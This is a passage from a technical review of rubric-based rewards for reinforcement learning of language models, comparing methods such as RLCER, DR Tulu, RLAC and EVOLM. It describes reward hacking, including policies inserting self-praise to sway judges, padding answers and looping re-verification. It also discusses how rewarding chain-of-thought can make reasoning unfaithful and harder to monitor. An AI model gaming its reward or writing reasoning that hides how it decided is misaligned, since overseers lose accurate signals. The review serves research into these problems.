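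The mistakes are rarely independent, because one judge usually marks every criterion. Policies have learned to insert sentences praising their own answer as relevant, and one such sentence can lead the judge to credit several criteria at once. A stronger judge makes fewer mistakes, but of similar kinds. Mahmoud and colleagues trained policies against a weak judge, gpt-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, and collected 53,447 cases in which the judge credited a criterion that three leading models all rejected. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same for both judges. About a third came from accepting an answer that met only part of a requirement, another third from crediting something the answer never stated, and the rest from accepting a related point in place of the right one. Criteria that each contain a single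 explicit requirement should reduce the first kind.

Criteria can also all miss the same flaws even when the judge makes no mistakes. If every criterion rewards including something, none penalizes padding or false statements elsewhere in the answer. Mahmoud and colleagues found that policies improved most on criteria of this type, while factual correctness, relevance and conciseness declined. *Checking the Checkers* reports that even after training with the strong judge, models that graded without a rubric preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% of prompts. Several criteria are therefore harder to game than one only if they would fail for different reasons, and a developer who writes them all in advance has to guess those reasons.

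### Comparing pairs of answers

One way to avoid the guessing is to look at the policy's current answers. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu et al., 2025) starts with human-written rubrics and adds criteria during training. For each question in the batch at each step, the method works as follows.

1. The current policy writes a set of answers. A second model, either the policy as it was before training or its version from the previous step, writes answers to the same question.
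2. An outside model, OpenAI's o3-mini, receives the question, the existing rubric and one answer from each source. It lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into criteria with positive whole-number weights. Its instructions tell it to watch for answers that exploit loopholes and to base every criterion on something in one of the two answers.
3. After eight such comparisons, a language model merges criteria that overlap, which leaves about eight.
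4. GPT-4.1-mini marks the policy's answers against both the human criteria and the new ones, and GRPO updates the policy.

The method then discards the new criteria. The next time the question comes up, it starts again from the human rubric and draws new criteria from the policy's current answers. This makes it hard for outdated criteria to accumulate, but a useful criterion survives only if the outside model produces it again.

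Rezaei and colleagues give a mathematical reason for adding criteria. Suppose that an answer's true quality is a weighted sum over a complete list of criteria, some of which are missing from the rubric. They show that

‖g_true − g_rubric‖ ≤ √(E‖∇ log π‖²) × (total weight of the missing criteria)

where each g is the average direction in which a reward pushes the policy's parameters, and the square root measures how sensitive the answers' probabilities are to those parameters. Less missing weight means a tighter limit on how wrong the push can be. The argument assumes that the added criteria belong on the true list, which nothing in the method guarantees.

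Their own example shows how a criterion drawn from an answer could reward an error. For a question about testing for carbon dioxide, they imagine a rubric that rewards only the mention of limewater turning milky. They say this rubric would miss desirable details, such as the statement that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. That statement is false, because sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky. A model can detect an extra claim by comparing two answers, but it needs outside knowledge to tell whether the claim is true.

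The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model, with about 1,500 general questions in one set of runs and 1,900 expert science and mathematics questions in the other. The table shows results for training on the human rubrics alone and for the variant that used the previous step's policy for comparison.

| Test | Before training | Human rubrics only | With new criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions, human rubric score | 55.4 | 61.0 | 63.2 |
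| AlpacaEval win rate | 30.0 | 46.4 | 55.0 |
| AlpacaEval, corrected for length | 28.2 | 28.0 | 30.4 |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 50.0 | 52.4 | 56.5 |
| Expert questions, human rubric score | 33.6 | 39.2 | 41.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond accuracy | 34.7 | 36.2 | 38.1 |
| GSM8K accuracy | 79.2 | 79.9 | 80.5 |

Every result favours the new criteria. The first and fifth rows are the most convincing, because the test rubrics came from people and included none of the added criteria. The largest gain, 8.6 points on AlpacaEval, falls to 2.4 after the correction for length, so longer answers probably account for much of it. The new criteria may encourage length. For a question about synthesizing a chemical from glyoxal, the outside model added 13 criteria. One required a concise answer, but most of the others called for more material, such as purification steps, cost analysis and plans for larger-scale production,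 and additions like these reduce an essential criterion's share of the total.

Comparing answers in pairs also made little difference on the general questions. A version that showed o3-mini one answer at a time scored 62.9, while the two pairwise versions scored 63.2 and 62.7. But the single-answer version did clearly worse on AlpacaEval. All these runs kept the human rubrics, so they don't show whether the new criteria would work on their own.

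### Using what the policy finds

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, studied a task that depends more on outside knowledge. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and scientific papers and write long reports with citations. Before training, they ran a search on each question and gave the results to a language model, which wrote a set of criteria that applied throughout training.

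During training, the policy makes eight attempts at each question. GPT-4.1 then receives the question, the existing criteria and all eight attempts, including what each search returned. It writes up to five new criteria, some rewarding strengths and others penalizing faults, or none if the existing criteria are enough. Because GPT-4.1 receives all the search results together, it has more information than the policy had on any single attempt. If one attempt finds an important study that the other seven miss, a new criterion can require answers to include it.

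GPT-4.1-mini scores each report 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion, and the method uses these scores to update the policy. It then removes any added criterion on which all eight reports got the same score, ranks the rest by the standard deviation of their scores, and keeps the top five for the next time the question comes up. In the main run, each question came up about every 280 steps, so the stored criteria are always somewhat out of date, and the new ones compensate for this.

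This rule removes saturated criteria, but a large spread is an imperfect sign of a useful criterion. With yes-or-no marks, a criterion that half the reports fail has a standard deviation of 0.50, and one that a single report fails has 0.33. A criterion for a rare but dangerous mistake therefore ranks below one for a common, trivial mistake. Random disagreement by the judge also increases the spread, just as a real difference between reports does. A criterion also disappears once every report meets it, even if it was the only thing preventing a bad habit from coming back. The permanent criteria guard against this only for problems that were anticipated.

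In a demonstration on a single question, the policy began answering with Python code when asked for a survey of a research field, as Kuba and colleagues had also seen. A fixed rubric had no criterion against this. The method soon produced criteria penalizing irrelevant code, and fewer answers then included such code.

Access to search results also made the criteria more specific, which makes them harder to satisfy just by mentioning the right words. Shao and colleagues measured the share of criteria that stated what the answer should say rather than naming a topic it should cover. It was 22% for criteria that a model wrote from memory, 56% for those based on the initial search and 52% for those added during training.

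The full training run raised the average score on four research benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, but changing the criteria accounts for only a small part of this. When Shao and colleagues trained with only the initial search-based criteria, the average score was at most 2 points lower, and the gap widened over time. In a shorter test with fixed criteria, the score was 55.6 with criteria written from memory and 56.7 with criteria based on a search. Searching before writing the criteria thus helped about half as much as rewriting them throughout training, and took much less work.

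Changing the criteria also makes the training reward harder to interpret. A flat reward curve may mean that the policy has stopped improving, or that it is improving while the criteria become stricter at the same rate.

### Naming only the likeliest fault

Both methods have a judge check every answer against a full list. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RLAC*, dispense with the list. They define a good answer as one that meets every possible criterion, so a single failure is enough to reject it, and the task is to find that failure. In symbols, training looks for

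max over policies, min over critics, of the average of R(s, a, c)

where s is the task, a the answer, c the criterion the critic chooses, and R is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not.

The critic is a second language model that starts as a copy of the policy. It reads an answer and names one probable error, such as a false date in a biography or an input that would break a program. A validator outside both models checks the claim. If the error is real, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0; otherwise, the rewards are reversed. Direct preference optimization then trains both models, so the critic gets better at finding errors while the policy learns to avoid them. Strengths elsewhere in an answer can't offset a confirmed error, but the reward also doesn't distinguish an answer with one error from an answer with ten.

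For factual text, the models wrote short biographies, and the validator was FactScore, which checks claims against Wikipedia. Wu and colleagues trained on 120 people and tested on 50 others. With an 8-billion-parameter model and eight-sentence biographies, the share of correct facts rose from 65.3% to 88.9%, compared with 86.7% for an existing method that checks every fact and 72.3% for training against a fixed reward model. The critic's method needed 76,800 checks, 5.7 times fewer than the 438,949 needed to check every fact. For four-sentence biographies it needed 4.4 times fewer, as expected if the number of checks in the exhaustive method grows with length. The critic's method produced biographies with slightly fewer correct facts than the exhaustive method, 24.3 on average against 25.1. FactScore was used in both training and the final test, so any errors it makes would affect both.

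For code, the critic proposed test cases. An instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter coding model improved from 55.1 to 56.6 on an average of nine benchmark scores, compared with 55.9 for a method that runs a fixed set of tests. Wu and colleagues report that their method used 192,000 test runs and the fixed-test method used 7.86 million, a reduction of more than 97%. But they trained on 2,000 problems, while the other method used about 22,000. Per problem, this is 96 test runs against roughly 360, so the critic accounts for a reduction of slightly less than fourfold and the smaller dataset accounts for the rest. These counts leave out the computing time needed to run and train the critic.

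The critic has to keep changing, as experiments with a frozen critic show. On code, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% in three rounds, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%. With 4-billion-parameter models writing biographies, the frozen critic led to a slightly higher share of correct facts (82.5% against 81.7%), but the policy had learned to include fewer facts. Its biographies contained 17.8 correct facts on average, compared with 21.6 with the trained critic and 19.6 before training.

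### The cost of outside help

All three methods depend on something outside the policy. Rezaei and colleagues used about 49,000 human-written criteria, and their method needs nine extra model calls per question at each step, before any grading. The final *DR Tulu* run took 70 days and about 27,000 GPU hours. More computers would not have made it faster, because limits on calls to outside services determined its speed.

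The outside model may not need to be much stronger than the policy. Shao and colleagues replaced both GPT models with Qwen3-8B, the model from which their policy started, to write new criteria and judge answers. After 1,000 steps, the average score was 58.3, compared with 59.6 with the GPT models and 53.9 before reinforcement learning. However, the policy had already learned from thousands of examples of research done by GPT-5, and web searches still supplied facts that Qwen3-8B didn't know.

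*RLAC* doesn't need a stronger model, but it does need a reliable validator. When Wu and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model with random verdicts instead of the validator's, its share of correct facts fell from 61.9% to 60.7%. A validator can check a date against Wikipedia or run code on test cases, but no comparable check exists for whether an essay is persuasive. Training the criteria writer alongside the policy would remove the need for an outside model to write the criteria, but the writer would then need its own reward.

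## Training the model to write criteria when correct answers are known

If the developer has the answer to every training question, it can use correctness to reward the criteria writer. A criterion stays in the rubric if attempts that meet it tend to be right, and the writer's reward depends on how many of its criteria stay. The policy still receives a separate reward for correct answers.

Sheng and colleagues turned this idea into a method called RLCER and tried it on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, using about 17,000 mathematics questions. They were mainly worried about underdetermination, so they applied the criteria to the chain of thought, the working a model writes before its answer. The same model solves the questions and writes the criteria, using different prompts. For each question, training goes through these steps.

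1. The policy makes eight attempts, each with a chain of thought and an answer.
2. For each attempt, the same model, now acting as criteria writer, reads the question and the attempt and writes 5 to 15 criteria. Merits carry 1 to 5 points and flaws −1 to −5. The writer does not see the correct answer.
3. A separate, frozen judge with 4 billion parameters marks all eight attempts on every criterion.
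4. A criterion is valid if the attempts differ on it and if meeting it has a correlation above 0.2 with being right.
5. An attempt earns 1 for a right answer or −1 for a wrong one, plus a score between 0 and 1 for the valid criteria. The criteria writer earns the share of its criteria that were valid, plus 1 if the rubric has the required format.

A right answer therefore always scores at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0. The criteria can change the order among right answers and among wrong answers, but they can't put a wrong answer above a right one. Training uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), which compares each reward with a prediction from a second network. GRPO would not suit the criteria writer, because each of the writer's eight rubrics is written in response to a different attempt, so the rubrics do not form a group.

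Doubao-Seed-1.6-thinking, a stronger model from ByteDance, supplied 20,000 worked solutions and 20,000 rubrics as starting examples for the model, and the judge learned from Doubao's verdicts. The researchers also wrote a prompt that asks for five kinds of criteria, covering planning, self-checking, clarity, focus and methods specific to the question. It also requires the attempt under review to score below the midpoint of its own rubric. Before they added that rule, Doubao wrote only criteria that the attempt already met.

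### What the correlation test lets through

Suppose that four of the eight attempts are right. If m attempts meet a criterion and k of those are right, the correlation is

(2k − m) / √(m(8 − m))

If four attempts meet a criterion and three of them are right, the correlation is (6 − 4)/√16, or 0.5, and the criterion passes. If only two of the four are right, the correlation is 0 and the criterion fails.

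Suppose four of the eight attempts meet a criterion unrelated to correctness, such as a request for bullet points. There are 70 possible sets of four. Sixteen contain three right attempts and one wrong one, and one contains all four right attempts, so the criterion passes in 17 of 70 cases, or about 24% of the time. For other values of m, the chance is often higher.

| Attempts that meet the criterion | Right answers needed among them | Chance that an irrelevant criterion passes |
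|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 2 | 21% |
| 3 | 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 3 | 24% |
| 5 | 3 | 50% |
| 6 | 4 | 21% |
| 7 | 4 | 50% |

An odd number of attempts can't split evenly between right and wrong, and a majority of one is enough to clear the threshold.

Sheng and colleagues used eight attempts, so these rates apply to their runs whenever half the attempts are right. Eight rubrics contain 40 to 120 criteria in total. Even if all of them were irrelevant and four attempts met each one, 10 to 29 would pass on average.

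An irrelevant criterion that passes also carries information about which answers are right, because the same eight attempts are used to select the criterion and then scored with it. Across the 17 passing cases, right attempts meet the criterion 76% of the time and wrong ones 24%, so the request for bullet points works as a noisy version of the answer key. It also pushes the policy towards bullet points. Attempts with bullet points gain reward when the criterion passes by chance, but lose nothing when chance favours attempts without them, because the test then drops the criterion. Over many questions, using bullet points therefore earns a net reward. One sample rubric in the paper gives 3 points for "hierarchical structuring (e.g., bullet points)".

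Using more attempts would let fewer irrelevant criteria pass. With 64 attempts, half of them right and half meeting the criterion, an irrelevant criterion passes about 4% of the time, but generating the attempts takes eight times as much compute. A threshold just above 0.5 would cut the 17 passing cases to one, but would also reject any criterion that four attempts meet unless it separates right from wrong perfectly. Selecting criteria on some attempts and awarding points on others would fix the leak with less compute.

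The test also weakens as the policy improves. With seven of eight attempts right, a criterion that four attempts meet passes by chance half the time, because the single wrong attempt only has to be among the four that miss it. With all eight right, no criterion can pass, because correctness doesn't vary and nothing can correlate with it. RLCER can therefore add detail to the reward only on questions where the attempts still differ in correctness. Once the policy gets every attempt right, the developer still needs harder questions.

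The test also can't detect bad reasoning that gives right answers. For example, crossing out the sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct. If four attempts do that, and four divide properly but one of those makes a slip, then seven of the eight attempts are right. A criterion requiring proper division has a correlation of −0.38 with being right and fails the test, while one requiring matching digits to be crossed out has a correlation of +0.38 and passes. Over many questions, crossing out digits would usually give wrong answers and the criterion would usually fail, so the method gives some protection against shortcuts, but only those that fail often enough to show up within a group.

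Criteria with negative points have a separate problem, because the judge marks them as met when the flaw is present. A real flaw should be more common in wrong attempts, so its correlation with correctness is negative and the test as published rejects it. The test accepts flaws that are more common in right attempts, which then lose points for them. The negative criteria therefore contribute nothing useful unless the code reverses the verdict before calculating the correlation.

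### What the criteria added

The figures below compare a correctness reward alone with the same reward plus RLCER's criteria. Both runs started from the same model and lasted 1,500 steps. Each figure is the average accuracy over 16 answers per question.

| Benchmark | 4B, correctness only | 4B, with criteria | 8B, correctness only | 8B, with criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 29.4 | 29.4 | 34.8 | 37.5 |
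| AIME 2025 | 30.2 | 30.6 | 32.5 | 33.3 |
| AMC 2023 | 79.5 | 81.9 | 84.5 | 86.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 44.2 | 44.9 | 46.6 | 48.8 |
| SuperGPQA, engineering | 39.8 | 40.2 | 42.9 | 45.0 |
| SuperGPQA, medicine | 28.5 | 31.6 | 38.3 | 36.5 |
| SuperGPQA, science | 42.9 | 41.8 | 48.8 | 50.3 |

The criteria helped in 11 of the 14 comparisons, made no difference in one and hurt in two. It is encouraging that the last four rows improved at all, since training used only mathematics. But the medicine row is a reason for caution about the size of the effects. On the same 100 questions, the criteria raised the smaller model's score by 3.1 points, its largest gain, and lowered the larger model's by 1.8. If changes of that size can go in either direction, a gain of 2.7 points on AIME 2024 could be partly luck, and Sheng and colleagues report no repeat runs to check this. The runs also had the same number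 of steps, but RLCER used more computing time because it has to write and apply eight rubrics for every question. With that extra time, the plain correctness run might have made more attempts per question.

To test whether the criteria writer needed training, one run with the larger model rewarded it only for the format of its rubrics. Average accuracy on the three mathematics contests was still higher than with the correctness reward alone, but the full method gradually overtook this run. With the validity reward, the criteria's average correlation with correctness rose during training, and the criteria became harder for the policy to satisfy. Chance alone would not make the correlation rise, so the writer was learning something. In the run without the validity reward, the correlation stayed flat and the policy satisfied more and more of the criteria, much as one would expect if the rubrics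 were becoming saturated.

Another run, which is harder to interpret, removed the reward for right answers and kept only the score for meeting valid criteria. Accuracy on AMC 2023 and AIME 2025 rose steadily, whereas a control that assigned random scores between 0 and 1 did not improve and at times dropped sharply. Sheng and colleagues conclude that the criteria give reliable signals even without outcome rewards. But known answers still decided which criteria were valid, and as the bullet-point example shows, even irrelevant criteria favour right attempts three to one once the test has selected them. That selection should therefore produce some improvement whatever the criteria are. A fairer control would give each attempt random verdicts, put those verdicts through the same correlation test, and train on those that passed.

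Accuracy rose again when the researchers placed generated criteria in the prompt as hints. This suggests some criteria contain usable advice, though generic advice might have helped as well.

### Using correctness to train the judge

Known correct answers can also be used to train the judge, while people keep control of the criteria. Two laboratories published systems of this kind in 2025, both with far larger models than those in RLCER.

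*Kimi K2* (2025), the report on a model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot, describes a "self-critique rubric reward" for tasks such as creative writing. The model answers a prompt several times, then acts as critic and ranks the answers by comparing them in pairs. It applies three sets of human-written criteria. The core set covers clarity and relevance, conversational fluency, and an objective tone. The second set is meant to stop reward hacking, and it forbids opening with a compliment or explaining why the answer is good. Annotators wrote the third set for particular kinds of instruction. The critic may weigh most of these criteria against its own prior judgement.

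The critic in *Kimi K2* is first trained on preference data. During reinforcement learning, it is continually updated using the policy's attempts at checkable tasks, which *Kimi K2* argues grounds its more subjective judgements in verifiable data. This link to correctness is much looser than in RLCER, where correctness on a question selects the criteria for that same question. In *Kimi K2*, correctness on mathematics and code is supposed to make the model a better judge of, for example, a condolence letter. It is not obvious why it should, since finding an error in a derivation may well have little in common with noticing the wrong tone in a letter.

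The finished model did well on open-ended tasks, with an 85.0% win rate in creative writing on the benchmark Arena-Hard and fifth place overall in a public ranking based on more than 3,000 blind human votes. Its training included much besides the critic, so these results are weak evidence of whether the transfer worked. The report acknowledges that the model may sound more certain than it should, because the report's rules discourage disclaimers and hedging and favour a single clear recommendation. Checkable tasks would be unlikely to correct this, since a right answer earns full marks however confidently the model states it.

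A mathematical proof has no final number to match, but experts can agree on whether it holds. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to grade proofs written in ordinary mathematical language, and trained a prover using the verifier's grades as a reward. The grading criteria are fixed: a complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a sound proof with minor errors or gaps scores 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed proof scores 0. Mathematicians graded a sample of proofs on this scale, and the verifier's reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its grade and theirs.

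Under this reward, a verifier could give a flawed proof the right grade while inventing the flaws, a loophole that applies to any judge trained on scores alone. The researchers therefore had experts grade the verifier's written analyses as well, trained a second model on those grades, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the second model's score for its analysis. The average quality score of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of grading accuracy. Because the second model's scores were used both in the reward and to measure the improvement, the true gain may be smaller.

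The prover has to write a proof and then grade it. Leaving aside the format check, its reward is

0.76 × (the verifier's grade) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the prover's own grade) × (quality of its analysis)

If the prover's analysis of its proof is well argued, the prover earns 1 for a correct proof that it grades correctly, 0.24 for a worthless proof that it grades as worthless, and 0 for a worthless proof that it grades as perfect. The researchers added the reward for accurate self-grading because the prover tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them.

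As the prover improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and the verifier needed new graded examples. At first people graded them with the verifier's help, but in the last two rounds the grading was automatic. The verifier analysed each new proof many times, and the second model checked every reported flaw several times. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest grade were confirmed by a majority of these checks, the proof got that grade. If no reported flaw was confirmed, it got a perfect grade of 1. The remaining proofs were discarded or sent to experts. Shao, Luo and colleagues report that the automatic grades agreed well with expert judgement in spot checks. However, the rule can't catch a kind of mistake that both models always miss, so a proof with only such mistakes would enter the next round labelled as perfect.

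Human graders, independent of the verifier, gave the final model's best proofs credit for five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 118 points out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the top human score was 90. The search for those proofs started from 64 candidates per problem, with 64 analyses of each, and ran for up to 16 rounds of revision. The scores are good evidence that the verifier can guide a search towards proofs that people accept, but weaker evidence about how much the joint training contributed, since a strong model with that much computing time might have done well anyway.

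### The objection to rewarding visible reasoning

Suppose a model guesses from the pattern of a question that the answer is 149, then writes a derivation to fit. On another attempt, it makes the same guess but writes that it is guessing. A correctness reward gives both attempts the same score. Criteria for planning and clear logic can give the first attempt extra points, and training then makes derivations written to fit a guess more common. People who read the reasoning to find out what the model is doing will learn less from it.

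*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several leading laboratories and institutes, makes the general form of this argument. When training rewards only the outcome, the chain of thought can contain things that would be penalized in the final output, such as a plan to cheat, and a monitor can look for them. Rewarding the reasoning directly may make it a less faithful record of how the model reaches its decisions, and the paper cites experiments by Baker and colleagues to support this. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says this worry is common across the industry, and that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

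Other work suggests that the damage would be hard to undo. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, defines faithfulness as the match between the written steps and the computation that produced the answer. It warns that reward models can score plausible explanations above faithful ones, and cites tests in which further training, examples in the prompt and direct editing of the model's internal activity each improved faithfulness only marginally.

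Rewarding correctness alone doesn't keep the reasoning faithful either. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found that faithfulness often fell as such training went on in models that read images as well as text. In *GRACE* (2026), training a model with 1.7 billion parameters on the task reward raised its accuracy but lowered its faithfulness score from 67.7 to 63.6 according to one judge and from 68.2 to 64.8 according to another. Adding a reward for faithful steps improved both accuracy and faithfulness. However, *GRACE* measures whether a supplied text supports each step, and a step can pass that test without playing any part in how the model reached its answer.

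Rewarding reasoning that looks good can also fail in simpler ways. When the image study gave credit only for correct answers with consistent reasoning, the model converged on shortcuts. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined policies trained on ordinary rubrics that credited visible effort such as rechecking. On AIME 2025, 48.1% of attempts fell into loops of rewriting and re-verifying, often without finishing. RLCER also prompts for criteria about self-checking, but its correlation test should reject them in groups where the loops lead to wrong answers.

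Xie and colleagues addressed this by attaching each criterion to the step it concerns and calculating the advantage for correctness separately from the advantage for the rubric. The share of looping attempts fell to 26.5%, and the share with a right answer and no wrong steps rose from 34.5% to 46.7%. They call the latter share a rate of faithful reasoning, but it measures whether the steps are correct, and a model can write correct steps after guessing. They also say that their method removes the incentive to loop, which is hard to reconcile with a quarter of attempts still looping.

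*Drop the Act* (2026) took a more direct approach, using a frozen probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to detect performative reasoning, which the model writes after it has already settled on an answer. Filtering the rewards with this probe cut performative reasoning by 11% to 100% across four domains. The probe is still a fixed scorer, so a policy might learn to evade it in a longer training run.

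Korbak and colleagues accept that supervising a model's reasoning could make it reason more safely, and that a large gain in alignment might justify a small loss in monitorability. A developer can reduce the conflict between the two by choosing which text to score. *DeepSeekMath-V2* scores the finished proof and the self-assessment but not the thinking before them, so it puts no direct pressure on the text that a monitor would most want to read. Some indirect pressure remains, because the same parameters produce both. RLCER scores the chain of thought itself, and its main comparison measures only accuracy, which would not reveal a loss of faithfulness. One check that Korbak and colleagues suggest is to alter the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. If it changes less often after training with criteria than before, the answer has come to depend less on the written reasoning.

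## Training the model to write criteria when no correct answer is known

RLCER could reward its criteria writer because every training question had a known answer. An essay or a reply to a worried patient has no such answer, so systems published in 2026 have based the criteria writer's reward on the policy's progress, the spread of scores a rubric produces, and agreement among several rubrics. A developer can compute all three without knowing what a good answer looks like, but for the same reason each can rise while the criteria get worse.

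### Treating later answers as better

Li and colleagues assume that training improves the policy, so that an answer it writes now is better than one it wrote earlier. Their method, EVOLM, uses one 8-billion-parameter model as both policy and criteria writer, with a different prompt for each role. The writer sees only the question. A frozen judge with 1.7 billion parameters then applies the rubric to a recent answer and to one from 20 to 100 training steps earlier. The writer's reward is

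R = 0.7 × (score of the later answer − score of the earlier answer) + 0.3 × F

where scores run from 0 to 1, and F is 1 if the rubric has the required format and 0 if not. A rubric that gives the later answer 0.9 and the earlier one 0.6 earns 0.51. One that gives both answers 0.9 earns 0.30, and one that gives them 0.6 and 0.9 earns 0.09. The writer and the policy take turns training with GRPO, and the policy's reward is its score under the writer's current rubric.

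The reward comes from a statistical model that uses rubric scores to explain a preference between two answers. The probability that the later answer is preferred is σ(m), where m is its score minus the earlier answer's score and σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−m). This model strictly implies a reward of log σ(m), whose slope falls from 0.73 at m = −1 to 0.27 at m = 1. A small increase in m therefore raises the reward more when the rubric ranks the answers in the wrong order than when it already ranks them correctly. Li and colleagues instead used m itself as the reward, which rises equally in both cases and so encourages exaggerated score differences. Suppose the later answer meets one criterion that the earlier one misses, and they tie on everything else. Raising that criterion's weight from 0.2 to 0.8 raises the reward from 0.2 to 0.8, whether or not the criterion matters that much.

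Li and colleagues also tried two kinds of pair that don't depend on progress over time. In the first, the policy reads its own answer, guesses the question, and answers the guessed question. The original answer counts as better, which teaches the rubric writer to check that an answer addresses the actual question. In the second, the policy answers once with a rubric in its prompt and once without, and the answer written with the rubric counts as better. The second kind is close to circular, because if the writer habitually asks for bullet points, the preferred answer will contain them, and other rubrics that ask for them will score it much higher. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) uses the same comparison to diagnose what the policy can do on each criterion, then trains the policy to answer without the rubric the way it answers with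 it. Li and colleagues describe all three kinds of pair as the default in their method section, but report in their appendix that the main run used only earlier and later answers.

The method doesn't check whether later answers are actually better. Suppose the small judge gives higher scores to answers that open by promising to cover every part of the question, and the policy learns to open that way. Only the recent answers then contain the promise, so the pairs label it as an improvement. A rubric that leads the judge to score the promise highly, perhaps through a criterion about completeness, produces a larger score difference between recent and older answers, and the policy's reward for making the promise grows. Keeping the judge frozen can't correct this, because the promise raises that same judge's scores. Pairs from beyond the peak of the overoptimization curves of Gao and colleagues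 would carry the wrong labels.

The ablations suggest that the choice of pairs matters little. Policies averaged 68.6% on twelve benchmarks when the paired answers were 5 to 20 steps apart, 69.3% at 20 to 100 steps and 68.9% at 100 to 300. Guessed questions and rubric prompts each gave 68.6%. The ablations don't include a run with randomly labelled pairs, which would show how much the results depend on correct labels.

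A comparison with expert rubrics gives better evidence that the writer learned something useful. Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1 use expert-written rubrics to rank answers to medical and research questions from two versions of the *DR Tulu* model. With the trained writer's rubrics, the small judge's choices matched this ranking on 58.4% of medical pairs and 59.3% of research pairs, compared with 53.0% and 57.2% with the untrained model's rubrics. Guessing would give about 50%, so training brought the writer's rubrics closer to the experts' priorities, but not by much.

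### Where the gain in benchmark scores came from

The fairest test of training the rubric writer is to compare it with the same 8-billion-parameter model without that training. With training, the average rose from 67.5% to 69.3%.

| Benchmark | Untrained writer | Trained writer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 73.7 | 86.2 | +12.5 |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 58.4 | 68.5 | +10.1 |
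| AlpacaEval (open-ended requests) | 45.9 | 42.2 | −3.7 |
| Average of the other nine | 70.3 | 70.5 | +0.2 |
| Average of all twelve | 67.5 | 69.3 | +1.8 |

The whole gain comes from the two programming benchmarks. Without them, the trained writer's policy averages 0.2 points less than the other policy. The method is meant for tasks with no correct answer, but the score got worse on AlpacaEval, the only benchmark of that kind.

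The programming scores also vary a great deal from run to run. Across Li and colleagues' ablations, HumanEval+ ranged from 71.9% to 88.8% and MBPP+ from 51.2% to 69.2%. Together, swings of that size can move the twelve-benchmark average by 2.9 points, which is more than the gain in the table. Some of this variation may come from differences in the ablations' design, but it is hard to find a pattern in it. The policies averaged 67.9% with a judge of 0.6 billion parameters, 69.3% with 1.7 billion, 66.5% with 4 billion, 67.1% with 8 billion, 69.0% with 14 billion and 67.7% with 32 billion. Li and colleagues suggest that larger judges tolerate vague criteria and so put less pressure on the writer to be precise. This might explain the drop at 4 billion parameters, but not the recovery at 14 billion.

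One ablation in particular weakens the case for the method. It removed the reward for correct format and gave the writer credit only for ranking each pair correctly, not for the size of the difference. By the end, only 23% of the writer's rubrics had a valid format, but the policy averaged 69.5%, slightly above the main run. An earlier version of the work, *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics*, also used a right-or-wrong reward and reported 70.0% with the 0.6-billion-parameter judge, compared with 67.9% in the later paper for a judge of that size.

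The benefit was less clear for other models. On OLMo-3-7B, the policy scored 64.0% with a trained writer and 63.9% with an untrained one. On Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 43.8% and 42.2%, but 1.3 of those 1.6 points come from AlpacaEval, where the policy with the untrained writer had collapsed, scoring 0.2%. On the published figures, EVOLM's 1.8-point gain could easily be chance. Repeated runs with different random seeds would settle whether it is real.

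### An answer key written by the model

For mathematics questions, training turned EVOLM's rubrics back into correctness checks. One training question asks for the largest area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48. Before training, the model wrote five criteria of equal weight, covering the formulas, the method, the calculation and the explanation. After 1,000 training steps, it put 80% of the weight on the answer being 144, 15% on using the formulas correctly and 5% on giving logical steps.

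The value of 144 is correct, since the best rectangle is a square with sides of 12, but it came from the model and no answer key confirmed it. If the writer makes a mistake, the policy loses most of its reward for a correct answer. Because the writer and the policy share their parameters, they are likely to make the same mistakes, and training reinforces them. R-Zero used the most common of several answers as its key, whereas here one rubric supplies the key for all eight attempts. Wording can also introduce errors. At step 500, the main criterion described the answer as "equivalent to the square of half the perimeter divided by 2", which gives 144 if the division comes before the squaring and 288 if it comes after.

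For questions with short checkable answers, Li and colleagues prompt the writer to include a decisive criterion that states the expected answer, with a very high weight "such as 0.8". They nonetheless present the heavy weight on the answer as a strategy that the writer learned. The answer 144 and its 80% weight were already there at step 100. In a comparison run whose writer was never trained, the heaviest criterion had an average weight of 0.68, slightly more than the trained writer's 0.64.

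Training made the criteria more specific. The share that named an exact value rose from 6.9% to 19.3%, and the share that were only short labels, such as "Keyword Frequency", fell from 21.9% to 0.3%. Specific criteria are easier for a small judge to apply, but a reward based on the judge's scores will favour whatever that judge can detect. For a person asking about a constant sense of dread, the rubric at step 100 gave 30% of the weight to clear, empathetic language. By step 1,000, tone had fallen to 10%, and 60% went to addressing the feeling and offering coping strategies, with examples listed in the criterion. A small model can detect a breathing exercise more reliably than warmth, although warmth may matter more to the person asking.

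### Rewarding criteria that separate answers

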